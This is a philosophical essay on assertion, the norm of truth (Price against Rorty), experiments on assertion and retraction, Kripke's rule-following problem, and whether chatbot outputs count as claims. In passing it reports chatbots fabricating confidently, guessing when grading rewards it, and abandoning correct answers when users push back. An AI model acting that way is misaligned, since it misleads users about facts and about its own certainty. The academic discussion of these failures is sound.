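# Truth standards, shared content and the claims of language models

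## What does it mean for a claim to answer to a standard that belongs to no speaker?

Assertion is the act of putting a claim forward as true. If a person phones home and says "The bridge is closed", the family may act on the claim, question it or pass it on. The claim can be wrong even if the speaker is sincere and has good reasons, and if it is wrong, it is wrong for everyone who makes it. Philosophers of language have long asked where this standard of correctness comes from. The question now also arises for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce such sentences in great numbers. Philosophers disagree about whether those sentences are claims at all.

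The sentence "The bridge is closed" might be used in five settings. On Monday, a driver reaches a barrier across the road and phones home to say it. On Tuesday the bridge is open again, but a second driver misreads a sign about next week's closure because mud covers the date, and phones home with the same words. A pupil in an English class reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet. The county's telephone line plays a recording of it that an official made on Monday. A chatbot outputs it after a user asks for the quickest way across the river.

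Both drivers assert that the bridge is closed. The pupil utters the same English sentence and understands it, but she doesn't assert it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) point out that someone can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone or practise pronunciation without asserting anything, even though the sentence is meaningful. The act of asserting is therefore distinct from the content, which is what a speaker claims when making a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces this distinction to Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. Peirce held that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition. Frege noticed that a speaker can use a sentence inside a longer one without asserting it. A driver who says "If the bridge is closed, we'll take the ferry" has not asserted that it is closed.

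Content is also different from wording. The two drivers used the same sentence to make different claims, one about Monday and the other about Tuesday, and only the first claim was true. A relative who replies to the second driver "I doubt it's closed today" uses different words but doubts exactly what he claimed.

The telephone message is an awkward case because the machine that plays it on Tuesday reproduces the sound of an assertion the official made on Monday. Mallory (2023) treats recordings and books as evidence of past linguistic actions, which they do not themselves generate. With automatic station signs and banks' form letters, nobody even composed the particular sentence that comes out. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the usual explanation that such text has a meaning because engineers designed the system to put its input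 data faithfully into words. They argue that this explanation does not apply to chatbots, because no designer settled which information a chatbot's sentence should express or which words should express it.

### Good reasons and being right

Warrant is the reasons or evidence that make a claim proper for a given speaker at a given time. The second driver had warrant, but what he said was false. A claim can also be true without warrant. A passenger who has seen nothing and simply prefers the ferry might say on Monday that the bridge is closed and be right by luck.

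Philosophers disagree about whether the second driver did anything improper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a cat owner who says "I have a cat at home" without knowing that thieves have just taken everything in the house, including the cat, and it reports several experiments on similar cases. In Turri's experiment, Maria relies on an inventory that wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most participants answered no when asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Reuter and Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was fallible, and that what she *should* say differs from what she *may* say. When they changed both features, most participants answered yes. Kneer also found that large majorities considered a well-supported false claim acceptable, and Marsili and Wiegmann found evidence that Turri's participants had interpreted "should" in terms of what would serve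 the speaker's goals.

The later studies suggest that most people would excuse the second driver, but not that they would call him right. The participants judged whether a speaker may make a claim, and the driver's family can accept that he was entitled to make his while telling him that the bridge is open. Marsili has proposed that an assertion purports to describe the world as it is, so a false one fails in its aim even when the speaker broke no rule. There is a further dispute about whether truth is itself a rule for speakers, in addition to sincerity and good reasons.

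The second driver's claim fails an impersonal standard, which does not vary with who makes the claim, who judges it or what evidence they have. On Tuesday the road crew knows all about the bridge, the driver's family has only his word, and a stranger three hundred miles away has no evidence. Any of them who claims that the bridge is closed that day is wrong.

The facts need not be independent of people. Bridges close because some authority closes them. An official with the power to do so might even close one *by* announcing "The bridge is closed". J. L. Austin would at one time have classed her words as a performative, an utterance that creates something new, whereas an ordinary statement reports what is already the case. The drivers have no such power, so they cannot close the bridge by saying that it is closed.

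"I like this coffee", by contrast, answers to a different fact for each speaker, namely whether that speaker likes the coffee. If Anna says it and Ben replies "Well, I don't", they have not contradicted each other. But the claim that Anna likes the coffee answers to the same fact whoever makes it. If she is only being polite, that claim is false, no matter who repeats it.

"This coffee is good" is harder to classify because it has the same grammar as the bridge sentence but may function like the other one. Bernard Williams, in work from 1966 that the Encyclopedia describes, distinguished discourse that states facts, such as the claim that the moon is about 384,000 km from the Earth, from discourse that evaluates, such as "Bardot is good". He held that anyone who treats "It is wrong to steal" as a moral assertion already supposes that there are moral facts. So we cannot tell from grammar alone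 whether a sentence answers to an impersonal standard.

### How a language model comes to output the sentence

A chatbot is built on a language model, which developers train in stages, starting with pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a higher probability next time. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes the question put to such a model as a very specific one, which is how a given fragment of text might go on.

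Pretraining does not check whether the training text is true. If road reports in that text often continue "The bridge is" with "closed", pretraining raises the probability of "closed", even if every one of those reports is false. On many subjects, true sentences still get a higher probability than false ones, because writers state that Madrid is the capital of Spain far more often than they deny it. Errors are more likely for facts that follow no pattern and that few people write down.

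Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, have a mathematical argument about such facts. They assume training text with no errors in it at all, and show that a well-trained base model should still produce some. The argument compares generating sentences with the simpler job of sorting them into valid ones and errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid sentences from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible errors. Let the language model do the sorting, by accepting any sentence to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set. An error that gets past this sorter makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model will output it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Mistakes of that sort therefore weigh at least twice as heavily in generation as in sorting.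 Once the valid sentences that the sorter wrongly rejects enter the calculation too, the bound is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model outputs an error, err$_{\text{sort}}$ is the sorter's error rate and $|V|$ is the number of valid sentences. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the sentences it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves this gap small.

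Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small, and no sorter can do well on a birthday that the training text never mentions. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Some models avoid these errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, but such a model fits the text very badly, and pretraining selects for fit. The state of a county bridge on a particular Tuesday seems to be the same kind of fact as a birthday, unless the chatbot can look it up.

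Post-training then adjusts the base model. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and further training shifts the language model towards text that scores well. Developers can also train for correctness more directly. Here a sentence can score lower because it is false, which never happened in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced some kinds of error, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

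But the reward depends on the scorer, and truth is only one of the things that affect how a scorer judges an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes confident fabrication partly to human raters, who often prefer a fluent, assured answer to a hedged one. Stone and Stojnić add that a reward model scores particular texts in particular dialogues, and that nothing guarantees it will consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over texts that convey another. Even a plain answer key can reward a false answer. If the key is a day out of date and lists a reopened bridge as closed, training on it rewards "closed".

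A test with an accurate answer key can still encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ points on average, which is more than an abstention earns whenever $p$ is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is positive only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, since a model might also output a wrong date because it cannot retrieve the right one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026)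 makes this criticism more generally, arguing that their analysis names both causes but does not separate them empirically.

### The act, the content and the state inside

Someone who asks whether a chatbot really claims that the bridge is closed could be asking any of three questions. The first is whether anyone or anything has asserted it. The second is whether the sentence on the screen has the same content it would have coming from a driver, so that it is false if the bridge is open. The third is whether the system has an internal state that represents the bridge as closed, and so would be mistaken if the bridge were open.

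People's own speech already gives reason to distinguish what a sentence means from what its speaker asserts or believes. The pupil with the worksheet produces a meaningful sentence but asserts nothing and may have no beliefs about any bridge. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants a patient named Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped at four, an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who medicates Jane at seven has followed the doctor's instruction, so his words had a content even though it differed from what he had in mind.

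With the chatbot, the answers could differ in more ways. Suppose it has no access to road reports and outputs "closed" only because that is a likely continuation, and the bridge happens to be closed. If the sentence has its ordinary content, it is true, yet the system need not represent the condition of this bridge. Or suppose the user mentions having just driven across, then insists that the bridge is closed, and the chatbot outputs "closed" in response. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that chatbots frequently back away from correct answers when challenged. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes test settings in which models take a shortcut even though closed-book questions show that the relevant facts were available to them. So an internal state might represent the bridge as open while the chatbot outputs "closed". Kalai and colleagues mention findings that a model's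 internal activations carry signals about factual accuracy, though a signal that correlates with accuracy may fall well short of representing a bridge.

Philosophers have combined the answers differently. Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true, and they set aside whether the chatbot means anything by it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world, but deny that the model makes assertions, because the people it interacts with cannot sanction it. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Stone and Stojnić discuss, hold that ChatGPT produces meaningful language, makes assertions and has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the outputs have even literal meaning.

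Some of these theories make the answer to one question depend on the answer to another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that outputs have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a fact about a model's internal states settles whether its outputs have content, and outputs without content cannot assert anything. Williams and Bayne report that many accounts also tie assertion to internal states, holding that only something capable of belief can assert. Stone and Stojnić reject the link between intention and content for both people and machines. On their view, a sentence gets its meaning from conventional forms with the right causal history and from its place in a conversation, and the nurse was right about what the doctor's sentence meant.

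## What does a norm of truth add to sincerity and good reasons?

The driver who misread the muddy sign was sincere and had good reasons, but his family could still tell him he was wrong. Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist philosopher, doubted that this verdict reflects a rule separate from sincerity and good reasons. His 1995 paper started from the pragmatist maxim that a distinction with no effect on practice should not matter to philosophy. Because people need to justify their beliefs to themselves and to one another, they look for evidence, give reasons and drop claims they can't defend. Rorty claimed that a further command to seek the truth would not change what they do.

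As Knowles (2026) explains in *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism*, Rorty accepted that a belief can be justified without being true, but thought that nobody can use the difference when forming beliefs. Whether a driver wants a true belief about the bridge or a justified one, the driver can only read the signs, ask people or go down to the river. The driver can't then compare the belief with the truth, because any check just produces another belief. Rorty left the word "true" some modest uses, such as complimenting statements we agree with and warning that a future audience may change our minds.

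Huw Price accepted Rorty's test and argued that truth passes it. He set out the argument in a paper of 1998 and again in *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003), which, as Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, recalls, he first presented in 1999 at a workshop with Rorty in the room. Price distinguishes three norms, and states each by saying when a speaker is open to censure:

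- If a speaker asserts that *p* without believing it, the assertion is incorrect and gives prima facie grounds for censure.
- If a speaker asserts that *p* without adequate grounds of her own for believing it, the assertion is incorrect and gives prima facie grounds for censure.
- If it is not the case that *p*, an assertion that *p* is incorrect and gives prima facie grounds for censure.

"Prima facie" grounds are grounds that other considerations may outweigh. The norms of sincerity and warrant concern the speaker's beliefs and evidence, while the norm of truth concerns only whether *p* is true. A speaker can therefore breach the norm of truth while meeting the other two.

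### A community without the norm

Price imagines people who lack the norm of truth to find out what it does. He calls these people the Mo'ans, and he calls their statements of opinion merely-opinionated assertions, or MOAs. The Mo'ans criticize only insincerity and poor grounds.

Suppose a Mo'an driver reads the muddy sign and tells his sister that the bridge is closed. She says it's open, because she has just seen lorries crossing it. She could accuse him of lying or carelessness, but she knows he believes what he said, and when he describes the sign, she agrees that anyone would have read it that way. She therefore has no complaint about him, and he has none about her. Both have voiced their opinions properly, so they move on without settling whether the bridge is open.

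An ordinary brother and sister would keep talking. She thinks he is wrong before she knows why he believes it. When she hears about the sign, she may excuse him, but she still thinks he is wrong. He can't simply note that their opinions differ, because one of them must be mistaken. So they start asking questions, such as when she was at the river and whether the sign gave a date. Price thinks this sense of addressing the same matter is automatic and mostly unconscious.

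The Mo'an driver can still treat his sister's words as evidence, as he might the sound of traffic on the bridge, and change his mind. If he ignores her report, he may fall short on warrant, and she can censure him for that. Quite a lot of reason-giving could therefore go on without a norm of truth, perhaps more than Price's description of the Mo'ans suggests. But the Mo'ans cannot think that one of them was already at fault before either had heard the other, if both had excellent reasons.

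### Why a new word would not help

It may seem that the Mo'ans only lack some vocabulary. We could give them a word "true" that obeys the disquotational schema:

$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

The Mo'ans would find the word "true" useful, because they could use it to endorse everything the ferryman said last week without having to remember any of it. But if the sister tells her brother, "What you said is false," the schema makes this equivalent to saying that the bridge is not closed, which she has already said. The Mo'ans judge it like any other merely-opinionated assertion, by asking whether she believes it and has grounds for it. She does, and her brother meets the same test when he says, "What I said is true." The siblings have gained only a second way to express the same two opinions.

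Introducing the word "incorrect" fails in the same way. Suppose the Mo'ans call a claim that *p* "incorrect" whenever it is not the case that *p*. The sister calls her brother's claim incorrect and he calls hers incorrect. Each grants that the other is using the word sincerely and on good grounds, and neither minds. In English, "incorrect" carries disapproval because its users already disapprove of the things they apply it to, and the Mo'ans can't acquire that attitude from a definition.

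Things would change if speakers were disposed to find fault with anyone who disagrees with them. If the sister regards her brother as at fault simply because he says the bridge is closed and she holds that it isn't, she can use the words "false" and "incorrect" to express that judgement. Price can say this and still be a deflationist, someone who denies that truth has an underlying nature, such as correspondence to reality. He thinks that other deflationists overlooked this use of "true" and "false".

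The disposition is only a default. Price notes that people can suspend it by saying "My own opinion is that P", which leaves room for someone to reply that she holds the opposite opinion. They also suspend it for many matters of taste, as when one person says that strawberry ice cream is the best, another says chocolate, and neither thinks the other has made a mistake. Philosophers call these no-fault disagreements, and Price counts them as exceptions that prove the rule. These exceptions also suggest a way to classify "This coffee is good" where grammar alone cannot, which is to watch how people react when somebody denies it.

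Price offers a passive and an active account of how the norm affects conversation. On the passive account, it makes argument possible. The brother's and sister's claims can't both meet the norm, so they have something to argue about if they already have a motive for settling the matter. On the active account, the norm also supplies the motive. People dislike being found at fault, so disagreement makes them uncomfortable, and they argue, look again or give way. Price's best-known image, of truth as "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another", seems to fit the active account better. Either way the community should benefit, because the siblings discuss what she saw at the river together with what he read on the sign, which may lead someone to wipe the mud off the sign.

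### Rorty's two replies

Replying to Price in an exchange published in 2010, Rorty first suggested that people attribute fault in a disagreement when cooperation depends on its outcome. Ice-cream lovers don't argue about flavours, but they would soon start if the producers decided to make only one. On this view, the brother and sister argue because they have to cross the river together, and no norm of truth is involved.

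Price answered that people also argue when they have no need to cooperate. Philosophers argue at length about questions that affect no joint action. People also disagree about whether a question matters for cooperation, and they think those who disagree with them about that are mistaken too. Knowles has more sympathy for Rorty. He points out that people often end a discussion with "Whatever", and that a pragmatist who wants to change how people argue need not worry if they currently argue about too much. This is a fair defence of Rorty's reforms. But Rorty's original claim was that a norm of truth makes no difference to behaviour. If people keep arguing when nothing practical is at stake, cooperation does not explain why, even if they would do better to stop.

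Rorty then changed his line of argument and questioned whether Mo'ans could exist. He asked why an interpreter should take their noises for assertions if they never try to correct one another. He argued that a person can't justify a claim by her own standards unless she knows what it is to justify it by other people's. He thought a practice of exchanging mere opinions could exist only within a larger culture that had plenty of real argument.

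Price welcomed this, because if removing the norm also removes assertion, the norm makes a very large difference to practice. He now calls the story of the Mo'ans an "imaginary genealogy", Bernard Williams's term for a fictional story about life without some concept that shows what the concept is for. Williams's model was Edward Craig's story about why people need a concept of knowledge. Such a story can be instructive even if nobody could have lived as it describes.

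That deals with the charge of incoherence, but the Mo'ans lack both a norm of truth and a practice of justifying claims *to each other*, and Rorty's complaint concerns the missing justification. A better comparison would be a community that holds its members to shared standards of evidence and lacks only the norm of truth. For example, a county might accept the posted sign as evidence that a road is closed, and everyone there might have read the muddy one. Everybody who says "closed" then meets the county's standard, and only the ferryman, who says "open" on a hunch, violates it. But the road is open, so under a norm of truth everyone else has made a mistake. Price made a related point in 2003, when he observed that people can challenge the standards of their whole community and often have.

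Two defenders of Rorty, Michael Bacon and David Macarthur, reply that justification as he understood it is never static. Macarthur says that a speaker who meets today's standards comes under immediate pressure to change her views when better information or methods turn up. So if somebody photographs the traffic on the bridge, the county has to reconsider its claims. But people who accept the photograph will also say that the county was already wrong yesterday, when its claims met every standard it had. It is hard to derive that judgment from a duty to revise that began only with the photograph.

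Knowles objects that Bacon and Macarthur, in defending Rorty, rely on a change of mind that Rorty announced in 2000, when the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg persuaded him that speakers do get particular things, such as snow or tables, right or wrong. If Rorty holds this view, Price's criticism largely fails to apply to him, but only because he now accepts a standard of getting things right. Knowles also observes that neither Bacon nor Macarthur explains no-fault disagreements. If every disagreement is a matter of justification to others, it is unclear why some should bring no censure.

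### What is the fault-finding for?

C. S. Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, held roughly that a true belief is one that would stand up however far people inquired. Price doubts that this could be the norm people follow in conversation. The brother and sister find fault with each other at once, without thinking about where endless inquiry would lead, and it is hard to see why Mo'ans who heard about that endpoint should care about reaching it together. Price also prefers to avoid the commitments about reality that he sees in Peirce's view.

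Defenders of Peirce say that Price exaggerates how heavy these commitments are and underestimates how much they explain. Peirce's account requires a fact about the bridge that does not depend on what anyone thinks. That gives people a reason to resolve their disagreements, since a driver with a false belief may eventually find the bridge closed or gone. On Price's account, people move towards agreement because disagreement is uncomfortable. It is less clear on this account why agreement reached by argument should be better than agreement reached because everyone is tired.

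This seems to be the most serious gap in Price's account. Paul Showler raises a related worry by asking what would happen if people learned that they find fault with dissenters only because of a natural tendency. Price thinks they would carry on, since we could no more stop caring about truth than about food or sex. He adds that if this knowledge did weaken the practice, that would be a reason to keep quiet about his theory, but no reason to think it false. Showler replies that someone worn down by endless ethical or political disagreements might well stop debating them after learning about the tendency.

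Knowles develops the worry into a dilemma. The norm's function may have nothing to do with helping people's beliefs track their environment. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, for example, hold that people argue primarily to persuade others of their own views. If so, learning about the function could undermine people's faith in argument as a way to find things out. If the norm does help people track their environment, they can keep that faith, but Price then seems to need a division between claims that track the environment and claims that don't. He has always resisted such a division because he wants a single account that covers talk of both bridges and values.

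Donald Davidson's story about the origin of the concept of error, which Price quotes, includes some of what Peirce's defenders want. Two creatures have learned to react alike to a type of situation. One day only one of them reacts, and the danger it anticipated never appears. The other creature's failure to react shows that something is wrong, but only the absence of the danger shows which of them was mistaken. A disposition to find fault with dissenters does not by itself show who is mistaken, since two people can find fault with each other forever.

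None of this defends Rorty's original claim against Price, whose argument requires only that people have the disposition and that it changes what they do. Whether they have it in the form Price describes is partly an empirical question.

### Do people object to false claims made for good reasons?

Experimenters have approached this question through a related debate about which rule a speaker must satisfy to assert something properly. The table shows how the four main candidate rules apply to the driver who misread the sign and to the passenger who said the bridge was closed and was right by luck.

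| Rule | Assert *p* only if | Driver with good reasons, claim false | Passenger with no evidence, claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | you know that *p* | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| Truth | *p* is true | breaks the rule | keeps it |
| Justification | you rationally believe that *p* | keeps it | breaks the rule |
| Belief | you believe that *p* | keeps it | keeps it, if she believes what she says |

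Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the knowledge rule, and John Turri's studies, including the one about Maria's missing Rolex, seemed to support it. In *The Truth about Assertion and Retraction*, Kneer and Marsili (2025) review the later work, including studies each of them ran, and conclude that the evidence now favours a justification rule. In Kneer's 2018 experiments, participants accepted well-supported false claims whether he asked what the speaker should say, what she was permitted to say or what was appropriate. They also rejected true claims that were poorly supported. In 2021 he found the same pattern among speakers of American English, German and Japanese.

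Turri disagrees. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* he reports that follow-up studies found a confound in Kneer's 2018 experiments, and that once the researchers removed it, the results again supported the view that truth is essential to proper assertion. Marsili and Wiegmann's work may explain why the two camps keep getting different results. They found that most participants in the Rolex study took "should" to be about Maria's aims. When they changed the tense of the story, among other things, most participants took the question to be about her obligations, and the majority now had no objection to the false claim.

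Defenders of the knowledge rule can reply that participants are merely excusing the speaker. If someone promises to meet a friend at the airport and his car breaks down on the way, he has broken his promise, but nobody blames him. Perhaps participants call Maria's claim permissible because she has an equally good excuse. Turri and Blouw did find that when a person breaks a rule blamelessly, between 49% and 56% of participants deny that she broke it. But Kneer and Marsili point out that a much larger share of participants accept well-supported false claims. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants say that the speaker had broken a norm *inadvertently*. That option removes the effect in Turri and Blouw's cases, but almost none of Marsili and Wiegmann's participants chose it.

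Kneer tested the excuse explanation in another way, with a story about Julie, who says that there is yoghurt in her fridge. In some versions she knows this, in others she has good reasons but falls short of knowledge, and in one her claim is false and unjustified. Participants rated whether she should say it, whether it was true, whether she had justification and whether anyone could reproach her. If participants were only excusing her, their ratings of reproach should account for the differences in their ratings of whether she should say it. Instead, their ratings of justification accounted for nearly all of those differences.

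A 2023 study by Pozzi and Mazzarella may be the most awkward one for Price, whose norms are about censure. It found that speakers who made confident claims lost some credibility when those claims were true but unjustified, but their reputations suffered no damage when the claims were false but justified.

### Taking it back

A second group of experiments examines whether speakers must retract what they said. Much of this work tests John MacFarlane's relativism about taste. On this view, the truth of a taste claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it, and a speaker must retract an earlier claim that is untrue by his present standards. In one of Kneer's vignettes, five-year-old John tells his sister Sally that fish sticks are delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them. Sally says either that what he said was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants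 disagreed with both statements.

Knobe and Yalcin studied "might" claims using a story in which Sally, who has no way of knowing where Joe is, says that he might be in Boston. George then gets an email in which Joe says that he is in Berkeley. On a seven-point scale, participants tended to disagree that what Sally said was false, but to agree that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer repeated the study and also asked whether she was *required* to take it back. Participants did not think she was. Marques, in *Falsity and Retraction*, reports further experiments on "might" claims that are also evidence against relativism.

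These results are only limited evidence about the bridge case. In the stories about fish sticks and Boston, participants did not think that the original claim was false, so there was no error to correct. The fish-stick result also fits Price's account quite well, since he expects people to suspend the norm of truth for matters of taste. A better test would be to give participants a plainly false claim, such as the driver's, and ask whether he may let it stand once he knows that the bridge is open.

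### Permission to speak and being mistaken

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that ordinary speakers think a well-supported false claim breaks the rules, although Turri would dispute that. The results count against Price's norm of truth if it is a rule about when people may speak.

A speaker can be mistaken without doing anything impermissible. Marsili proposes that a false assertion fails in its aim, and Kneer and Marsili illustrate this with a penalty kick. A kick that hits the post has failed even if the player broke no rule, and even if he was trying to miss. They also compare the rules of assertion to traffic regulations, which don't forbid accidents as such but require drivers to behave in ways that make accidents less likely.

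Price can accept most of this if he puts less weight on censure. His argument against Rorty depends on a contrast between people who let two well-supported opinions stand and people who think one of them must be wrong. The sister can think her brother is wrong without blaming him for speaking or trusting him less next week. The experiments challenge the active account of the norm, at least where it relies on people's fear of disapproval. If speakers suffer so little for false claims made for good reasons, something else must be driving people to argue. They may simply want to know whether they can cross the river, which would bring Price closer both to Peirce and to Rorty's first reply.

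The experiments also leave Price's main claim untested. Participants read a story about Maria that included whether she owned the watch, so they were not in disagreement with her. To test Price directly, an experimenter would have to give two people good but conflicting evidence on some question, let each see that the other is sincere and well informed, and record whether they drop the matter or start asking questions. Choosing a question with no practical consequences would help to distinguish Price's explanation from Rorty's.

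### A mark for any speaker

The same set-up gives a behavioural sign that a speaker, human or not, has the norm. Suppose a speaker has claimed that *p* and then meets someone who denies it, apparently sincerely and on good grounds. A speaker who has the norm will treat at least one of the two claims as mistaken. She will ask for reasons or offer them, and if she gives up her own claim, she will treat it as having been wrong when she made it. She will do this even when nothing practical depends on the answer, though often not for matters of taste such as ice cream. A Mo'an would accept both opinions as properly voiced and would not pursue the disagreement.

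A speaker who agrees with whoever spoke last may say "closed" to one person and "open" to the next. She avoids disagreement without finding fault with anyone, including her earlier self. So if a chatbot backs away from a correct answer when challenged, that alone doesn't show that it has the norm of truth. Researchers can test whether it holds every speaker to the same standard. The output "That's incorrect" isn't much evidence either, because the Mo'ans could have the word "incorrect" too, and it changed nothing for them. A tester has to look at what the chatbot does with the two claims afterwards.

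## Can a pattern of use settle what would be correct?

The second driver's claim is incorrect by the norm of truth because the bridge is not closed. This assumes it is already settled which bridges the word "closed" applies to. The driver, like everyone, learned the word from a limited number of examples, which did not include this bridge on this Tuesday. If past use doesn't settle how the word applies to a new case, it doesn't settle whether he was wrong either.

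Acting in accord with a rule is different from following it, and the difference matters here. British drivers must keep to the left. A woman who keeps left on an empty lane because the surface is smoother there acts in accord with that rule, but she would change sides if the right were smoother. A driver who follows the rule keeps left because that is the rule. If he drifts across the line while looking for his sunglasses, the rule still applies to him, and he would agree that he had made a mistake. Following a rule thus involves being guided by it, in a way that makes some of the follower's actions mistakes. It is hard to say what this guidance is.

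The American philosopher Saul Kripke made the difficulty famous in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and didn't claim that Wittgenstein would have approved of his version.

### 68 + 57

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. (Everyone has in fact gone higher, but everyone has some limit, and the argument works with any limit.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. What he disputes is that she ever meant addition by "plus". Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

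$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every answer she has given so far is right for both functions. For instance, she said that 12 + 10 is 22, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. The functions first differ for 68 and 57.

The sceptic agrees that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it's false, some fact about the speaker must make it false, and he asks what that fact is. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen has him ask what makes her so sure of what she used to mean. He grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, so his question isn't about whether she remembers correctly. If nothing in that record favours plus over quus, she has no past meaning to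 remember. The fact he asks for would also have to show why she *ought* to answer 125, given what she meant.

The same construction works for ordinary words. Let "quosed" apply to closed bridges up to the end of Monday and to open bridges from Tuesday on. Everything the driver has ever called closed was also quosed. If he meant quosed by "closed", what he told his family on Tuesday was true.

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who bases meaning on the norms that govern the use of words, argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that the regularities in a person's behaviour can't by themselves settle which rule she is following. Any finite stretch of behaviour displays indefinitely many regularities, and whatever she does next will continue some of them. Unless something else picks out one regularity as the rule, she can't make a mistake.

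The second problem arises if we try to pick out the rule by stating it. Kripke's example is an instruction to count $x$ marbles into one heap and $y$ into another, then push the heaps together and count them all. This helps only if the speaker means counting by "count". Her past use of that word also fits "quounting", which agrees with counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining heaps of 57 or more. She would need another rule for applying the word "count", then one for the words in that rule, without end. Brandom concludes that people must be able to treat performances as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule, and he builds his theory of commitments and entitlements on that idea.

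### Replies to the sceptic

One reply is that the woman was disposed to answer 125 all along, and according to dispositional theories, meaning plus consists in having such dispositions. She would have given that answer if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, which rules out quus. But the sceptic can switch to a function that agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so everything she is disposed to do fits both addition and this new function, which the Encyclopedia calls skaddition.

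We could ask what she would say if she had a longer life and a larger brain. Kripke's sceptic answers that nobody knows, since a person altered that much might go insane or begin to follow a rule like quus. If we stipulate that she would still carry out her intention to add, we assume what we set out to explain. It may help to break the disposition into smaller ones, such as adding two digits, carrying, and moving one column to the left. She has all of these now, and together they determine the answer to a sum of any length. The sceptic will still ask what makes "one column to the left" apply to columns she will never reach.

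Mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say she is adding badly, but if her answers determine what she means, she is computing some other function perfectly. Kripke thought almost every objection to dispositional theories came down to this one, that dispositions show what a person will say but not what she ought to say. Philosophers including Simon Blackburn, Hannah Ginsborg and Paul Horwich have defended such theories, and the dispute is still open.

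Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, so we should prefer it as an account of what she meant. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. David Lewis used simplicity differently. He suggested that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. The naturalness of addition is then part of what *makes* "plus" mean plus. This answers the sceptic, provided we accept that some functions are objectively more natural than others, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

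Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, stops looking for a fact that makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". He asks when other people may say that she does, and why saying so is useful to them. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough. If she starts answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57, they stop saying it, and the grocer no longer lets her add up the bill. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth has nobody to correct him. Whatever seems right to him is right, so the word "right" doesn't separate correct answers from those that only seem correct.

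Blackburn objects that a community is in the same position as Crusoe. Its members' dispositions are finite too, so their agreed answers fit skaddition as well as addition, and whatever seems right to all of them is right. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, argues similarly that if explaining correctness by rules leads to a regress, so does explaining it by participation in a practice. Kripke did deny that the correct sum is by definition the one most people would give. Even so, communal correction explains how people hold one another to a rule but not how a whole county could be wrong about its bridge, which an impersonal standard has to allow for.

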